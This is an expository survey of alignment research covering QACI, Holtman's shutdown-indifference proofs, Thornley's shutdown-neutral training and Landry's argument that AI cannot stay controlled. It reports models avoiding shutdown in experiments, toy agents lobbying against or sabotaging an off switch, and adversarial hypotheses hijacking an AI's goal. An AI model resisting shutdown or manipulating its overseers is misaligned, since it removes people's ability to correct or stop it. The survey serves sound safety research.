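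The interpreter may be impossible in its assumed form. Replies can form chains only if one reply can use the value of another. The person could then answer a yes-or-no question with "If the interpreter reads the reply to this question as yes, then no; otherwise yes." This reply means no if the interpreter reads it as yes, and yes if the interpreter reads it as no or as nonsense. The definition has to cover every possible reply, including ones a sensible person wouldn't write.

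The commenter Cleo Nardo gave Leake a similar example and traced the problem to Alfred Tarski's theorem that a rich enough formal language can't define its own notion of truth. The usual remedy is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can interpret only those below it. Nardo pointed out that this would produce a different QACI for each level. The flaw looks repairable, but it shows how much difficulty a single assumed function can conceal.

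Readers also found the work hard to get into. One complained that it was "heavy on math but light on explaining what it's even trying to do", while another made a deck of flashcards to help people learn it. Leake openly acknowledged having no education in mathematics and said barely anyone else was willing to do the job.

More importantly, the formalisation contains definitions but no theorems. Leake and Persson don't prove that an AI with this goal would behave well, or even that the right file would receive most of the weight. MIRI's reviewers and Wentworth's critics had proofs to check, but a critic of QACI can only ask whether the definitions are complete and capture what Leake wanted.

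### Precise but uncomputable

A definition can be exact even if no computer could work out its value. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that, under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in all of these environments, but is itself uncomputable.

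QACI has the same difficulty in at least two places. Its search uses programs that finish on every possible input, and no program can reliably tell which ones those are. Its interpreter may also have to evaluate replies such as "1 if this program ever stops, otherwise 0". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program stops. Brute force would be hopeless even without these obstacles, since there are more than $10^{300}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits.

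Leake answers that the AI only has to make reasonable guesses. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* objects that chaos would prevent any being, however intelligent, from computing history forward. Leake replied that nobody can calculate what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but the neighbour was more likely to be thinking about his own family than about Leake's. A more capable AI could refine such guesses indefinitely. The critic accepted that QACI did not fail in the way the post had claimed, but still doubted that any computer could recover the past in fine detail.

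The reply shows that a limited AI could estimate QACI's scores. Acting on those estimates is riskier, because the AI looks for the action with the highest one. Suppose it considers a million actions and judges 99.9 per cent of them correctly. It is still wrong about 1,000, and if it badly overrates even one harmful action, it may choose that one. An approximation therefore has to be accurate about the top-ranked actions, not just on average. It also has to predict what someone would conclude after years of imaginary reflection, and nobody can check that prediction as they could check a guess about the neighbour.

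Leake proposed treating the goal and the AI as separate problems, solving each on the assumption that the other was solved. That is a sensible way to begin, but the two interact, because the AI's mistakes about the goal partly determine what it ends up pursuing.

### Finding the wrong file

Leake saw locating the files as a major weakness and distinguished two ways it could fail. In a naive mislocation, the mathematics picks out something close to the intended file, and swapping it produces garbage. For example, a computer may hold one copy of a file on disk and another in memory. If the mathematics changes the copy on disk while the person reads the one in memory, the person never sees the new question. Leake hoped that such errors would behave like random noise and that the correct hypotheses would outweigh them.

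In an adversarial mislocation, another agent plants false files or replies to control the AI. That agent could be a hostile AI on Earth or a distant alien civilisation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses a general version of this worry. When a reasoner weights all possible programs by simplicity, some simple programs may contain intelligent agents with reasons to influence the result. QACI's main defence is to count only the matches closest in time to the question, from before a later AI could fill the universe with forgeries.

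A small hostile share of the weight could change the AI's choice. Nardo supposed that 5 per cent might go to malign hypotheses. Suppose the intended people would score action B at 0.90 and action C at 0.88, while the hostile agents score B at 0 and C at 1. B then averages 0.855 and C averages 0.886, so the AI chooses C. Nardo suggested picking one hypothesis at random and following only that one, which would leave a 95 per cent chance that hostile agents had no influence.

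Averaging comes out of this better than Nardo feared. If hostile hypotheses have a share $w$ of the weight and the intended people have the rest, the chosen action can fall short of the best one, on the people's own scale, by at most

$$\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For $w = 0.05$ the bound is about 0.053. The hostile agents can decide between actions that the people score almost equally, but they can't win approval for an action that the people score far below the best. Under Nardo's method they would have a 5 per cent chance of complete control. The protection weakens as $w$ grows, and at $w = 0.5$ the bound reaches 1 and excludes nothing. Nobody has calculated $w$ for QACI.

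Leake listed further problems that might raise it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so hostile AIs across the branches might produce every possible file, including the right one. Leake asked for help from someone who understood the physics better. Another problem is that the imagined week takes place in a world like ours, where somebody else might launch an unsafe AI before the person has finished writing.

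### Testing QACI today

In *QACI*, a post about the location problem, Leake thought that the method might be "experimentable with to some extent". A test could use the dialogue's example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Researchers would hide a random pattern in the grid, list every program up to a certain length, and see which ones QACI's rule favoured. If the favoured programs scrambled the rest of the grid when they replaced the pattern, that would count against the rule. Koen Holtman has tested his own formal proposals in toy simulations. A reader of Leake's post asked for something simpler still, an example that described the question, the answer and the AI in terms of things people can measure.

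The chain of replies could be tested without any AI. Leake remarked that the idea would have made sense to someone before the industrial revolution, given a magical way to send messages into the past. A research team could give each volunteer a fixed time to work on a hard problem and let each pass only written notes to the next. If long chains drifted off the subject or built up errors, QACI would have a problem that better mathematics couldn't solve. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, since a relay of strangers working for a few hours differs from one person repeating the same week.

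Neither test would check the central claim, that a vastly capable AI pursuing this goal would do good. Leake also had a reason to discount evidence from existing systems. In the 2023 theory-of-change post, Leake argued that people observe no powerful AI with a coherent goal because, in worlds where someone built one without solving alignment, everyone died. On this view, the limits of current AI are little evidence of how hard the dangerous kind is to build. One commenter called this an unverifiable claim about parallel worlds, and another saw no need for it, because the ordinary history of computing explains why nobody has built such an AI. The commenters have the stronger case, because Leake's argument would fit almost any history of AI in which people survived to discuss it, and so the history we observe can't support it.

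### Working backwards from a solution

Orthogonal chose which problems to work on by a method it called backchaining. Researchers start with a remotely plausible story in which the world survives advanced AI, then work back to what that story requires. The aim is to avoid spending years on confusing questions that turn out not to matter. Leake's example of such a question was "what is the shape of human values?" QACI avoids it by making the AI's goal refer to what certain people would decide, so nobody has to describe human values first.

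This also answers a common objection, raised by one reader, that human morality depends on fuzzy judgements that no simple formula can capture. QACI would leave those judgements to a human and use the formula only to identify that person's reply.

Another reader liked backchaining but wanted to see QACI solve an easier problem first, such as making an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. A reply on behalf of Orthogonal argued that diamonds are harder, because a formula for "diamond" has to stay correct however our understanding of physics changes, while a string of bits is the same under any theory. The reply added that a weaker AI might use QACI's scores to choose something modest, such as a textbook or a page of advice. But that AI would still have to estimate what people would say after their long reflection, which is most of the difficulty of the full task.

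QACI also needs an AI that nobody has worked out how to build, one that takes a mathematical expression and tries to find the action that scores highest. Developers train today's systems on examples and rewards, and know of no way to give them a formula like this as a goal. The AI would also have to be sealed off so securely that its chosen action was its only influence on the world. One commenter thought the scheme wouldn't work at all until the AI was strongly superintelligent, whereas a safer plan would let people increase the AI's abilities gradually.

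Leake did not want a public solution to this part, because a machine that could pursue any formal goal could pursue a bad one just as well. In *Orthogonal*, Leake had promised "significant caution" about ideas that could speed up dangerous AI. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from distinguishing an unpublished design from one that doesn't exist, so they can give credit only for what they can examine.

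### Requirements that nobody has listed

Leake raised a problem that applies to every alignment proposal, including QACI. Imagine three groups, each about to switch on a different kind of AI and trying to convince the others that its own is safe. They have no agreed list of what a safe design must do. One may have a proof that its AI resists a certain kind of attack, while another has reasons to think its approach avoids the problem and a third doesn't believe such attacks are possible.

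People who heard Leake's ideas prompted this by asking which part was supposed to lead to a good world. The question was uncomfortable because Leake had been asking it of people who thought alignment was easy and who seemed unable to see what their plans lacked. If they could miss a basic requirement, so could Leake. Leake hoped that a few simple conditions might imply all the others, as the logical induction criterion implies many separate properties of good reasoning, but had no such set.

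A commenter replied that the only way to convince people is to show the system working, as the Wright brothers did with their aeroplane, and suggested testing AI in simulated worlds. Leake answered that an AI might recognise the simulation and behave well until it got out. The commenter planned to raise the AI in worlds so primitive that it would have no concept of a computer.

A reader who tests a proposal against every known failure case, as the fourth of the six questions recommends, will still miss failures that nobody has thought of. ARC's list of counterexamples had the same limitation. More critics with different backgrounds would help, but QACI had few.

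### What became of QACI

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* recorded $55,000 in publicly announced funding for QACI in 2023–4, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It listed "none found" under critiques. Nardo's objections and the argument about simulating the universe were available in forum posts and comments, but were evidently easy to miss. The review named one piece of work from 2024, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*.

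That work belongs to a successor, ESP. Leake had also begun a second version of QACI, which would have identified the user as whoever was interacting with the AI's computer instead of relying on a random file, but came to see ESP as an improvement on it. ESP takes the AI's starting beliefs from a state of knowledge, in the hope of avoiding hostile hypotheses. One commenter asked whether the scheme would fail if the user's statements were fundamentally wrong and nobody had noticed.

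Someone proposed identifying QACI for an AI with an informal English description, perhaps with the help of natural latents. Leake objected that a superintelligence could exploit any loose wording. Leake preferred to keep formalising by hand and wrote that "we've barely tried".

In March 2026 Leake's forum profile still listed Leake as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, and the organisation's donation page still carried its founding announcement. QACI seems to have faded without anyone refuting it. Critics had little to refute because it included no theorem or AI design, and the gaps in its specification are still open.

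## Koen Holtman's proofs about agents that accept shutdown

QACI's critics had definitions to examine but no theorems. Koen Holtman, a systems architect in Eindhoven who describes his AI safety research as self-funded, works on the narrower problem of how to build an AI agent that lets people switch it off. Since 2019 he has published theorems with full proofs, as well as a simulator that anyone can download.

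### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and three colleagues set out the problem in 2015. Many theoretical agents have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and choose the actions they expect to score highest. An agent that scores outcomes by the number of cars it makes will make no more cars once it is off. It therefore has a reason to protect itself from its off switch, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. Soares and his colleagues wanted a utility function that met five criteria:

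1. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A natural idea is to reward the agent for accepting shutdown. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. If a press of the shutdown button gives it a bonus of 8, the agent still does better by resisting. If the bonus is 12, it does better by pressing the button itself, or by alarming people until they press it. Only a bonus of exactly 10 leaves it indifferent. Researchers call this approach utility indifference.

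But the right bonus changes with circumstances. If the agent finds a better way to make cars and now expects 15 from carrying on, a bonus of 10 is too small. Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, proposed that the agent calculate the bonus itself when someone presses the button.

In their 2015 paper, Soares and his colleagues examined a formula of this sort and found that a bet could defeat it. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that will press the button if the agent loses a coin toss, then bets on the toss. The formula sets the bonus at what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. Here the button stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so an agent that loses receives the value of winning. Since it can't come out behind, it takes the bet at any odds. They concluded that the problem was still wide open.

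### A factory that lobbies

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) studies the problem in a toy world where an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, which earn it a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, which earn 1 each. At the end of step 6, people will press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", and from then on each petrol car earns a reward of -2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

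Without a bonus, the agent obeys the button but lobbies against it. In most of the simulations, one step of lobbying delays the button press by 0.6 steps. To lobby for one step, the agent makes one fewer petrol car, which lowers its reward by 2. Each step of delay raises its reward by 10, because ten petrol cars are worth 20 and ten electric cars are worth 10. One step of lobbying therefore gains the agent 6 and loses it 2, ignoring the small discount it applies to later rewards. If one step of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the button is never pressed in the factory's lifetime.

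Raising the reward for electric cars to 2 after the press removes the incentive exactly. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. The designers would have to get this number right before they switched the agent on. Holtman's agent instead receives a single bonus at the moment of the press:

$$f_c = V_N - V_S.$$

$V_N$ is the total reward the agent could expect after the press if its normal goal stayed in force, and $V_S$ is the total it can expect under the goal that replaces it. If the press comes with ten steps left, $V_N$ is 200 and $V_S$ is 100 (again without discounting), so the bonus is 100. The electric cars and the bonus together are worth 200, as much as if the press had never come. In the simulations this agent never lobbies, even when one step of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

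The bonus doesn't weaken obedience, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The agent still has to choose between earning 100 with electric cars and losing 200 with petrol cars.

The bonus also makes the coin bet less attractive. Holtman's formula works from the situation after the agent has lost, so a losing agent no longer receives the value of winning. In the simulator, the agent with the 2015 formula bet with a 30 per cent chance of winning, while Holtman's agent declined any bet with less than even odds. Holtman's agent still took good bets, and if building the arm used no resources, the prospect that losing would press the button did not deter it, which breaks the third criterion.

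### What the theorem covers

Let $\pi_R(x)$ be the action that Holtman's agent takes when the world is in state $x$. Let $\pi_N(x)$ and $\pi_S(x)$ be the actions of two simpler agents, one with only the normal goal and one with only the goal that applies after the press. The main theorem is that

$$\pi_R(x)=\begin{cases}\pi_N(x) & \text{before the press,}\\ \pi_S(x) & \text{from the press onwards.}\end{cases}$$

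Holtman writes out the agent's planning as a tree of possible futures. Wherever a branch reaches a button press, its value is $V_S + (V_N - V_S)$, which equals $V_N$, so he can replace the branch with one in which no press occurs. Doing this throughout the tree leaves the planning of an agent without a button.

The theorem needs three conditions:

- The world must let each of the three agents keep its reward function intact, and doing so must be among its best options.
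- The reward for an event must not depend on which reward function the agent is running.
- Nothing outside the agent may react to which reward function it is running.

The first condition concerns what Holtman calls utility preservation. Earlier models placed the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing could alter it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman placed the function inside the world, and his agent judges every future by its present reward function, so it has a reason to protect that function, including the part that makes it obey the button. He attributed part of the negative result of 2015 to the older kind of model.

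Holtman wrote that his agents satisfy all five criteria, but the theorem establishes only the first and the fifth. For the second and third, he relied on engineering to ensure that tampering with the button would leave the agent worse off. In the simulator, the agent left the button alone if tampering cut that step's production by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it if tampering increased production by 1 per cent. Holtman suggested a control centre that regularly sends the agent a signed message giving it permission to continue, with a missing message treated as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or raid the centre.

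Holtman expected advanced agents to prefer helpers they could stop, because plans change. That is plausible but unproved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no reward function always meets all five criteria. This doesn't contradict Holtman, because his theorem covers fewer criteria and applies only in worlds that meet his conditions.

### Side effects in the simulator

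Until people press the button, the agent plans as if they never will, even when it can predict exactly when they will. In one run, it stops production at step 6 to improve its petrol-car line, and people press the button before it can use the improvement. In another, it will lose the ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it gives up one car at step 3. It doesn't give up the car, so a few steps after the button is pressed it has nothing useful to do.

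Holtman fixed the second problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with only the later goal couldn't achieve a minimum reward. The penalty also stops the agent from building a second petrol line that ignores stop signals. It doesn't keep the agent from building an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars.

In another run, the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own bonus formula. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Each car is worth 2, so a further penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raises these numbers by 5,000, and the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warned against making this penalty enormous, because the agent might then spend a great deal on protection from meteorites or give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

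Holtman found the most interesting side effect through the proof. He couldn't complete it without the third condition, so he asked whether an agent could gain by breaking that condition. It could, by building a device that halves electric car production whenever it detects an agent with only the later goal. The device never interferes with the real agent, which has the full reward function. But the real agent calculates $V_S$ by considering an agent with only the later goal, and the device would halve that agent's production. With ten steps left, $V_S$ falls from 100 to 50 and the bonus rises from 100 to 150. The real agent then collects 250 in total, more than the 200 it would get without a press, so it lobbies for an earlier press.

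Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage. In his improved formula, the imagined agents have the same reward function as the real one, so no device can tell them apart. This formula needs only a form of the first condition.

His next paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent whose goal people can update repeatedly through a special terminal. It also makes a weaker claim, that the safety layer suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people "partially, and sometimes fully". By then Holtman had found a case where an agent met every criterion on his list and still lobbied for other reasons. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) generalised the approach. A counterfactual planning agent models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, finds the best action there, and performs the same action in reality.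 Holtman used the method to design an emergency stop button and a safety interlock that halts an agent before it can improve itself explosively.

### What a neural network need not satisfy

The agent in the 2019 simulator doesn't learn. It predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulated world. Holtman argued that the proof also covers learning agents with imperfect knowledge, provided their beliefs are sufficiently consistent. Those beliefs can be wrong. If the agent thinks that carrying on is worth 12 when it is worth 10, it will expect a bonus of 12 and remain indifferent to shutdown. But it will stop being indifferent if it uses 10 when it plans and 12 when it calculates the bonus, and ordinary training doesn't rule that out.

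A trained neural network may also have no reward function to correct. Developers use rewards to adjust the network during training, but the finished network doesn't necessarily contain the reward function or try to maximise it. They could add Holtman's bonus to the training rewards, but the theorem doesn't cover what the network would learn from them. The theorem also assumes that the agent's sensors report correctly, so nothing else can pass for a car.

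Holtman answers that many people in the field expect that engineers could rebuild any very capable AI as a utility maximiser without making it less intelligent. Even if that is true in principle, nobody knows how to do it with a large neural network. The gap between the model and the world is therefore much wider here than in the bridge designs he used as a comparison.

### How the field received the papers

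Holtman posted his papers on the preprint server arXiv, and a shorter version of the 2020 paper appeared at a conference. On alignment researchers' forums, he had trouble getting people to read past the abstract. One commenter, who hadn't yet read the 2019 paper, said they would be "very surprised" if it fulfilled its abstract's claims. Another said he was sceptical that anyone had solved the problem and that he probably had time to read only one paper.

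One question was how the agent could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman replied that it didn't need to, because any press should stop it. This is a good answer about shutdown buttons, but some readers took corrigibility to mean something broader, a general disposition to help people find and correct the AI's mistakes, even while it makes ambitious plans. Holtman had assumed that readers would connect the word with the 2015 list of criteria. None of these objections identified a wrong step in his proofs.

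Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the 2015 authors, said that outsiders occasionally wrote papers claiming to have "totally just solved" corrigibility. Holtman replied that this was where things got "somewhat personal" for him.

Some forum users later began referring to "Holtman's neglected result". Holtman wrote that he couldn't fully fault the world for neglecting the 2019 paper, because it was full of dense mathematics. He was more upset about the reception of two follow-ups he had written to make the same results more accessible. By then he was busy with European AI policy and no longer had time for the discussions.

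### A mistake that readers missed

A lack of careful readers can also leave an error in place. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. He included a formula for how much power a person has, and expected an AI that maximised it to be obedient. The formula draws two sets of values at random, $v$ and $w$, and compares two imagined cases in which the person really holds $w$. In the first case the person acts as though they held $v$, and in the second they act on $w$. The formula scores both outcomes by $v$ and subtracts the second score from the first.

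The following year he announced that it might do the opposite. To see why, suppose a person wants either A or B, with equal probability. Getting what they want scores 10, getting the other thing scores 0, and a ruined world scores −100 whatever they want. The AI can see both what the person wants and what they ask for.

| How the AI behaves | When $v$ and $w$ agree | When they differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
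| Always does what the person asks | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| Ruins the world if the request matches the person's real wishes, and otherwise obeys | −100 − (−100) = 0 | 10 − (−100) = 110 | 55 |

The second AI scores eleven times as high. Since people usually ask for what they want, it would usually ruin the world.

Harms found the flaw while working through a toy problem at another forum user's request. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it, and he knew of no colleague at MIRI who had seriously checked the formula. He apologised, added warnings to the original posts, and considered two repairs. One dropped the subtraction, but the AI might then gather power for itself whenever a person's request was ambiguous. He advised people to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale.

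Harms still favoured corrigibility as a single goal, and said so separately, so readers could see which part of the proposal had failed. He had warned them from the start not to trust his mathematics. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

### Testing a shutdown proposal on trained models

Some trained models already resist shutdown in experiments. In one experiment described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.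 A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence that a model would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic and people had explained their reasons.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a formal proposal that researchers can test on such models. He recommends training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. An agent choosing between a short run and a long one should pick at random and then do its best within that length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is.

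Suppose an AI is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can spend effort to change these chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but the summary will then score only 1 if it shuts down early or 7 if it shuts down late. The effort raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that simply maximises expected score would make the effort. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because the summary would be worse whether it shut down early or late.

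Thornley and his co-authors, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried the idea on simple agents in small grids and published the results in a machine-learning journal. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks. They put each agent through the same task 32 times. Its reward on the $i$-th run is

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

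where $c$ is its score, $m$ is the best possible score for a run of that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $n$ is how often it has already chosen this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the short run both times so far. On its third run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the short run again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of a long run that merely offers more points.

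In the grids, agents collected coins and could touch a button that delayed shutdown. The team scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that splits its choices evenly. An 80–20 split scores 0.72. In grids they had not seen before, agents with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77 under two standard training methods, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The agents with the new reward also collected more of the coin value available for their chosen length, 74 per cent compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the agents with an ordinary reward.

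In the first version of the forum post *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, two small language models reached almost perfect neutrality. Before the new training, their most likely choice was to delay shutdown at a cost on more than half of the test questions, compared with 1 per cent or fewer afterwards.

In October 2026 the team reported that the order of the answer options had partly produced these results. A model that tends to pick the first option can look indifferent to shutdown if that option is the safe one. They repeated the experiment with four other models, shuffled the options, and let the models reason briefly before answering. They trained each model on 2,048 questions in five separate runs, then tested it on 500 questions like the one about the legal case, asking each question eight times. Another 300 questions offered only a small gain from delaying shutdown.

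| Model | Paid to delay: ordinary reward | Paid to delay: new reward | Small gain: ordinary reward | Small gain: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A model that fully met Thornley's condition would score 0 per cent in every column. Training moved all four models in the right direction, but on the main test they still gave something up to delay shutdown in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers. Their neutrality was much higher, between 0.65 and 0.88, on questions like those in training, where they only chose a run length. The models had learned to choose at random between lengths, but had only partly learned to avoid giving something up for a delay, which is supposed to follow from that.

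Greater randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the effect of the new training. Randomness would pull the rates towards 50 per cent, but two of the models fell below that on the small-gain questions, though Granite only just did. The models also still chose sensibly on other questions. They almost never gave anything up to bring shutdown forward, and they nearly always changed its timing when doing so improved their work.

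These tests still used written questions about imaginary shutdowns, which the models had no real means of delaying. The team plans to test agents that operate computers. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists Holtman's work among several earlier solutions, many of which are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. Thornley's proposal is easier to test, but it shares one difficulty with Holtman's, which is that the agent might build helpers that resist shutdown. When a reader asked about this, the reply was that the condition alone doesn't rule it out. The team expects exact copies to inherit the agent's neutrality. It also expects attempts to build other helpers to be easy to notice, because the agent won't spend resources to hide them.

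Thorstad objects that neutral agents can achieve much less than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley has argued that his agents would be useful in the everyday sense too, at least where they can't choose how long they run, and the team intends to test this next.

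## Forrest Landry's argument that advanced AI cannot be kept safe

Holtman and Thornley looked for AI designs that let people stay in control. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that no design can do this in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, has explained and defended the argument on alignment researchers' forums. Holtman published complete proofs that few people read, whereas Landry's defenders and critics could not agree on whether he had offered a proof.

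### Machines that make their own parts

Landry and Ellen call the argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material a system is made of. The argument applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, defines as self-sufficient learning machinery. This means hardware and code that keep learning and produce all their own replacement parts without help from people or other living things. Today's AI systems depend on people for chips, power and repairs.

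To replace worn-out parts, such machinery would have to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its parts and code would vary. Some variants would happen to change their surroundings in ways that led to more copies of themselves, and those variants would spread even if nothing in the system intended it. Ellen compares this to feathers, which evolved without a plan.

Intelligence may be a poor defence against this, because a tiny piece of genetic code can take over the behaviour of a far more capable animal. The parasite *Toxoplasma*, for example, makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces in the cat.

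The conditions that machines need can be deadly to people. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C. A chip factory today can't harm too many people, because it relies on workers and an economy of suppliers. Fully automated factories wouldn't depend on people, so only deliberate control would restrain them.

Ellen describes control as a loop in which the system detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its goals, and corrects its course. He argues that the losses compound from step to step. If each of the five steps handled 99 per cent of harmful effects, the loop would handle about 95 per cent, and at 90 per cent a step it would handle about 59 per cent. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a shorter version of Ellen's post, adds that error correction removes the variants whose harm it can detect and leaves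 the others to spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

The argument doesn't assume that the AI starts with bad goals, so it would apply even if other researchers solved alignment as they usually define it. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

### Nine steps

Will Petillo, with Ellen's help, broke the argument into nine steps. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), he aimed only to show that the argument was plausible and took no position on whether it was true. Sorting the steps by type, which Petillo did not do, shows where the disagreement lies.

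| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings | Empirical, with some formal support |
| 2. Machinery that modifies itself has effects it can't foresee | Empirical |
| 3. Some of its parts come to act in more "growth-oriented" ways than intended | Empirical, but "growth-oriented" has no measure |
| 4. Selection favours those parts | Formal once someone defines fitness; empirical when applied to AI |
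| 5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have | Undefined, because "amount of control" has no unit |
| 6. Parts that serve their own needs gradually replace the rest | Follows if 4 and 5 hold |
| 7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Empirical |
| 8. Self-sustaining machines have an advantage over living things | Empirical |
| 9. The machines eventually destroy all biological life | Conclusion |

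The selection that Landry describes in step 4 begins after the machines are running, whoever designed them, so one common objection does not address it. As *The Selfish Machine* recounts, Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems have no reason to develop a drive for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them.

Ellen and several readers agreed that the argument depends on step 5. Petillo wrote that proving it was beyond the scope of his post and offered an intuition instead. In a box of gas, the random motions of the molecules average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't predict the results of its own actions.

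Even so, it might control them, because a controller can keep looking and correcting. Let $e_n$ be the amount of uncorrected harm at check $n$. Suppose that harm multiplies by $a$ between checks, that the controller then removes a fraction $c$ of it, and that an amount $d$ of new harm appears:

$$e_{n+1}=a(1-c)\,e_n+d.$$

Suppose harm doubles between checks and one new unit appears each time. Starting from zero, a controller that removes 60 per cent of the harm at each check will keep the total below 5 units for ever, but one that removes 40 per cent will let it grow without limit. Both controllers are incomplete, as step 1 requires, but step 5 holds only for the weaker one. In this model, any controller that removes more than half of the harm at each check will keep the total bounded, so limits on control don't imply that control must fail.

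Landry's defenders could reply that $c$ would not stay fixed, because selection favours whatever the controller misses. Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, adds that evolution works through every physical interaction between the machinery and its surroundings, while a control program works only through computation. This is the best case for step 5, but evolution could have this wider reach and still be slow. Landry's defenders would have to show that selection weakens the controller faster than an intelligent system could improve it.

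### The dispute over reading the work

Paul Christiano, who ran the ELK contest, followed links to one of Landry's essays and explained in a forum comment why he would not go further. The essay said it was "100% possible to know" that safe AGI is impossible and compared its proof to Galois theory, which can show that some equations have no general solution of a certain kind. Christiano wrote that he would welcome an argument like that, but that the essay neither contained a proof nor pointed to one. It relied on the term "IM triple", and he could not find a definition in the essay or on the web. He thought the scientific community would probably consider the writing "crankery", though he allowed that this might be a blind spot on its part.

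He also objected to the essay's substance, saying that the long-term effects of having a child are hard to predict too and that the essay didn't explain why building an AI was different. Ellen answered that a child needs the same temperature, air and water as everyone else, whereas an artificial system doesn't. This difference is real, but it matters only if steps 5 and 7 are true.

Ellen objected that Christiano had dismissed years of work after lightly reading one overview, based on first impressions and because the conclusion seemed unbelievable. Ellen saw a double standard, because Christiano had once written that it "feels" as though it should be possible to avoid serious misalignment, and readers had accepted this without a proof. Landry wrote that he had used the "100%" phrase on purpose, to help him identify readers who put social signalling ahead of rigorous reasoning. Such a phrase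 will also turn away careful readers who have little time.

Another critic, who read more, looked through a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics and couldn't make sense of it, partly because it gave words such as "proof", "theorem" and "omniscient" unusual meanings. The critic found about 50 pages of Landry's articles reasonably coherent but far too confident, then asked why failures would build up when factories notice and correct theirs. Ellen replied that factories depend on people, and later remarked that he had received no answer.

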